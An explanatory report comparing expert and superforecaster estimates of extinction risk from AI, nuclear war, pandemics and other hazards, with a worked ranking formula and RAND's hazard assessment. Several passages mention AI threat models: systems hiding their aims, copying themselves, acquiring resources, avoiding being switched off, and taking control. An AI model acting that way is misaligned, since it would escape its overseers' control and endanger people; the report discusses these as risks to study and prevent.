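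Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, goes further, telling Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that predictions of extinction by AI are not. But a forecast that AI will kill everyone within ten years would be disproved if anyone were still alive after that. Her objection is stronger against a forecast of a 10% chance, because people would probably survive whether the true chance was 10% or close to zero. The best answer would be to test the steps that lead to extinction. Researchers can check whether AI systems hide their aims or help people make viruses, and then revise the overall estimate, although nobody could safely test the last step.

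Whether the chance of extinction from AI is 2% or 17% matters to a government that has to divide a budget, because 17% would put AI well above Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 2% would put it below. The difference matters less to someone deciding whether to act on AI at all. One reader of Hanania's article thought both estimates called for much the same policies, because either risk would be far too high to accept and the aim would be to make it many times smaller.

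## Which threats do researchers put first, and why?

Two researchers can accept the same probabilities and still put different threats first. They may disagree about how much worse extinction is than a disaster that kills billions, how soon a threat will arrive, or how much good extra money would do.

### The case for AI

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put AI first because they think a superintelligence would easily defeat humanity and leave no survivors. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that diplomats should give preventing extinction by AI a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to stop large AI training runs.

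Risking nuclear war to prevent superintelligence makes sense if Yudkowsky is right about who would survive each. The XPT superforecasters' figures imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would leave almost nobody alive, while Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who thinks an AI would probably spare people, or that superintelligence is still far away, has much less reason to take that risk.

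Ord ranks the threats in the same order but is much less certain. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, which is three times his figure for engineered pandemics and a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the risk from misaligned AI several orders of magnitude above the risk from all other causes. The superforecasters' figures don't support a gap that large, since their 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is only about five times their figure for nuclear war.

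*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut the risk from AI by about 1%. Even if that means only a hundredth of Ord's 10%, the delay would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk. On Ord's figures, another year of exposure to other dangers would add about 0.001 points from nuclear war and 0.033 from engineered pandemics, so the delay would still be worthwhile. This result depends heavily on the 1% estimate, which assumes that people would use the extra year to make AI safer.

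### The case for pandemics and nuclear war

In Scientific American, Vermeer calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". Unlike superintelligence, warheads and dangerous pathogens already exist. He also doubts that forecasts giving AI a 0 to 10% chance of causing extinction are much use to policymakers.

Vermeer gives more weight in his ranking to disasters short of extinction and to dangers with better evidence. He isn't claiming that nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill everyone. His team thought that some people would most likely survive even if every warhead went off. He could therefore agree with Ord about which threat is most likely to leave no survivors and still put nuclear war ahead of AI.

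Richards and colleagues argue that extinction by AI should not be a global priority on par with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They would let some research continue, but they point out that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year and that academics can't study every risk. Time spent on a rogue superintelligence would leave less for mass surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers.

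They compare the case for putting AI first to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. This is a good reply to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but a weaker one to someone who multiplies a large but finite harm by a probability of 0.38%.

Their other comparison is with asteroids, on which the world spends relatively little because a major strike is so unlikely. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, estimate that an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole world hits about once in 10 million years, or a 0.001% chance per century. The superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI by 2100 is 380 times as high. The comparison therefore works only if the superforecasters have greatly overestimated the danger from AI, even though they are among the less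 worried forecasters. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but they give no figure.

### The case against a list of hazards

Arnscheidt, Kemp and colleagues think that ranking hazards separately misses much of the danger. They think researchers have paid too little attention to the weaknesses that turn a local shock into a global one. A war and a pandemic could both cause famine by disrupting the same trade networks, so a government could reduce both risks by making those networks sturdier, without knowing which disaster would come first.

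A list of threats with an entry for nuclear war would still count only part of the risk from war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that a war that doesn't itself threaten humanity could still push countries to use weapons of mass destruction or fund the development of worse ones.

Reducing shared weaknesses could also help indirectly, because a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid or regulate AI. But sturdier trade networks and larger food stocks would do little to stop an AI that had taken control and whose goals required the land. The approach is much better suited to preventing global catastrophes than to protecting the last survivors from such an AI.

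### How much worse is extinction?

Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than the loss of 99% of humanity because of all the people who would never be born. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a steady population and lifespans of about 100 years. That is about 61,000 times the number alive now.

The philosopher Émile Torres rejects this way of counting in favor of what Torres calls an "equivalence view", which holds that extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. Nobody would be left to miss the later generations, so their absence does not make extinction worse. On this view, if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, the end of humanity would not be bad at all.

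Torres still wants to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, because it would cause more deaths than any other. People who knew that nobody would outlive them might also suffer in ways that people in other disasters don't. A few philosophers go further, including David Benatar, who thinks a world without people would be better but doesn't think that justifies killing anyone.

Torres, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury argue that focusing on extinction can draw attention away from catastrophes that people, especially marginalised and Indigenous peoples, are already living through. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that Bostrom's idea of humanity's potential draws heavily on transhumanism, the hope of using technology to go far beyond present human abilities. Most people may not share that hope, so they may not regard losing that potential as a catastrophe.

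Cremer and Kemp also warn that fear of extinction could justify extreme measures, such as pre-emptive attacks or authoritarian government. Yudkowsky's willingness to risk a nuclear exchange is the kind of conclusion they warn about. Their warning is a strong reason to limit what governments may do to prevent extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely or that preventing it is a mistake.

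### A ranking worked through

The XPT's figures show how much the ranking depends on these values. The calculation gives each threat a score:

score = P(catastrophe without extinction) × average share of people killed + P(extinction) × weight

A weight of 1 means counting only the deaths of everyone alive, roughly as Torres would. Including the future generations Sagan counted would raise the weight to about 61,000.

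For superforecasters, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is 4% and the chance of extinction from nuclear war is 0.074%. Subtracting one from the other leaves 3.926% for a catastrophe with survivors. The same subtraction for AI is 2.13% − 0.38% = 1.75%. The XPT doesn't say how many people would die in these catastrophes, except that it must be more than 10% of humanity. If the average is 20%, the scores are:

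nuclear war = 3.926% × 0.2 + 0.074% × weight

AI = 1.75% × 0.2 + 0.38% × weight

At a weight of 1, nuclear war comes first, with a score of 0.86% to AI's 0.73%. With 8.2 billion people alive, those scores correspond to about 70 million and 60 million expected deaths. The two scores are equal at a weight of about 1.4, and AI comes first at higher weights.

| Average share killed in a catastrophe with survivors | Weight above which AI comes first |
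|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 14% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 5.7 |

At a weight of 1, the ranking depends on whether the average catastrophe kills more or less than about 14% of people, and nobody can estimate the toll that precisely. Someone who gives even modest weight to future generations would put AI first in every row.

The table assumes that AI and nuclear catastrophes with survivors are equally deadly. If the average death toll were 30% for nuclear war and 15% for AI, the weight would have to exceed 3 for AI to come first. If it were 15% for nuclear war and 30% for AI, any weight above 0.2 would be enough, so AI would lead on deaths alone.

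The forecast date matters more. On the superforecasters' figures for 2050, assuming the average catastrophe kills 20% of people, AI comes first only if extinction is given a weight above 11. On their figures for 2030, nuclear war comes first whatever the weight, because they thought it more likely to cause both catastrophe and extinction by then.

AI ranks first in the experts' estimates for 2100 at every weight, provided the average toll is the same for both threats. But each group of specialists assessed only the threat it studies.

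A question's wording can also distort estimates of very small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the wording probably had less effect on the XPT's participants, who had more experience with the subject or with probabilities. But if the superforecasters' extinction figures for both threats were ten times too high, the weight needed to put AI first would rise from 1.4 to about 12.

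### Whether or when

Timing also explains much of the disagreement between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a project that brought together 22 people from both sides. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

However, both groups gave a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of the kinds of mental work that matter to the economy. Their forecasts for the next 1,000 years were also fairly close. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Such outcomes include extinction and cases in which AI causes the population to fall by at least half and makes life much worse for people. The sceptics therefore saw a substantial risk from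 AI, though their 30% covers more than extinction.

A sceptic of this kind might reasonably fund work to prevent nuclear war now and work on AI safety later. But nobody knows how long it will take to learn to make powerful AI safe. If it takes decades, starting late could be a serious mistake even if the danger is far away.

More discussion may not settle the disagreement. Participants spent about 50 to 100 hours on the project, and their views barely moved closer together. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, but the answer to even the best of these would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

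One question was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics put the chance of this at about 1%, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

### What more effort would change

The largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to spend money on. Hadshar points out that if nobody can reduce the risk from AI, its size makes no difference to where money should go. By the superforecasters' estimates, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But if a given sum could remove 6% of the nuclear risk or only 1% of the AI risk, spending it on preventing nuclear war would reduce the risk of extinction more.

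How much other people already spend on a threat also matters. Before and after the tournament, the XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion if nobody were already spending money on these risks. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear war than to AI.

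Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought preventing nuclear war deserved more money in total, but that work on reducing AI risk was underfunded at the time. If so, people who disagree widely about the danger from AI can still agree on where to spend additional money. These answers are from 2022 and concern hypothetical money, so they are a poor guide to how much funding work on AI risk should get now.

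Markets are unlikely to adequately fund work to reduce any of these threats. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an argument by Jason Matheny that a person who pays to reduce the risk of extinction gets no noticeable benefit. Companies do have a reason to pay to make AI behave well enough to sell, but a superintelligence may need more than that to be safe.

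Estimates of how much each policy reduces the risk would be a better guide to spending. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* asked experts and superforecasters for such estimates on several policies. One policy would link all the nuclear-armed states through a crisis communication network protected against cyberattack. Another would have each of those states formally review how a launch could happen by accident.

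### What institutions have done

The best-known public statement on priorities is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. It calls for preventing human extinction by AI to be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its signatories.

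The sentence gives no probability and doesn't rank the three risks, so people with very different estimates could sign it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it would be foolish to ignore a warning from so many leading experts, many of them independent of the industry. That is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but a government couldn't work out from it how much to spend. Richards and colleagues, who wrote partly in response to the statement, object to it because they take "global priority" to mean one of society's highest priorities.

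The US government has taken a different approach. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and officials asked RAND to help. The resulting study by Willis and colleagues covers six hazards:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
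| Severe pandemic | No single figure, and human behaviour is raising it | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered diseases |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4 °C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years for the largest impacts | Geological records and observations of the sky |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weaker on their global effects |

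Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. They recommend that governments make plans where the evidence is good enough and fund research where it isn't. They expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall over the next decade, and the other four risks to rise, though they can't say how much the risk from AI will increase.

Their summary mentions human extinction as a possible result of nuclear war and asteroid impacts. For AI, it mentions human disempowerment and the worsening of other catastrophes, whereas the forecasters rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The summary is also in tension with RAND's 2025 finding that nuclear weapons most likely could not kill everyone, but the two don't quite contradict each other, because the summary claims only that extinction could happen. Moon worked on both studies, including the nuclear part of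 the first.

Sorting hazards by evidence suits an emergency agency, which has to know what it can usefully prepare for, but the method favours dangers with a long history. For AI, it means doing research before planning, which is sensible unless powerful AI arrives before the research is finished.

### Measures that serve several pathways

Some measures would be worthwhile under several rankings, while others make sense only for people who worry about one particular threat.

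| Measure | What it helps against |
|---|---|
| Fewer nuclear weapons | Deliberate war, accidents, and an AI that gains control of the weapons |
| Food stocks and foods that need little sunlight | Nuclear winter, large asteroids and supervolcanoes |
| Protective equipment for essential workers | Natural, accidental and engineered pandemics |
| Preventing war between major powers | Nuclear war, biological weapons and a rushed race to build AI |
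| Research on keeping AI under control | AI takeover and smaller harms from AI |
| Nuclear crisis communications and launch reviews | Nuclear war |
| A ban on making mirror bacteria | Mirror bacteria |
| Asteroid deflection | Asteroids |

The link between war and AI rests partly on forecasters' judgement. In Karger's project, the people worried about AI said a long war between major powers would greatly change their estimate of the risk, perhaps because governments would spend heavily on AI.

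Once prevention has failed, extinction by AI has the least in common with the other threats. Willis and colleagues list ways to recover from each of the other five hazards, such as stockpiling food or evacuating people, but they leave recovery out for AI because what would happen is too uncertain. Anyone who puts AI first therefore has to rely mainly on prevention and early control. One option Willis and colleagues list is to pause AI development until safety protocols are in place, which is close to the shutdown that Vermeer opposes.

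Vermeer argues that AI safety research is worthwhile even to people who doubt that AI could kill everyone, because it also prevents smaller and more certain harms. *ARCHES* adds that safe and powerful AI could automate much of the work of preventing other disasters, for instance by designing vaccines more quickly. But *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that this isn't a good reason to hurry AI development if AI is more dangerous than the threats it would remove.

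Measures can also interfere with each other. Rules against releasing AI models for anyone to download might prevent a dangerous one from spreading, but Richards and colleagues warn that such rules could also make AI companies less transparent and help a few of them become monopolies.
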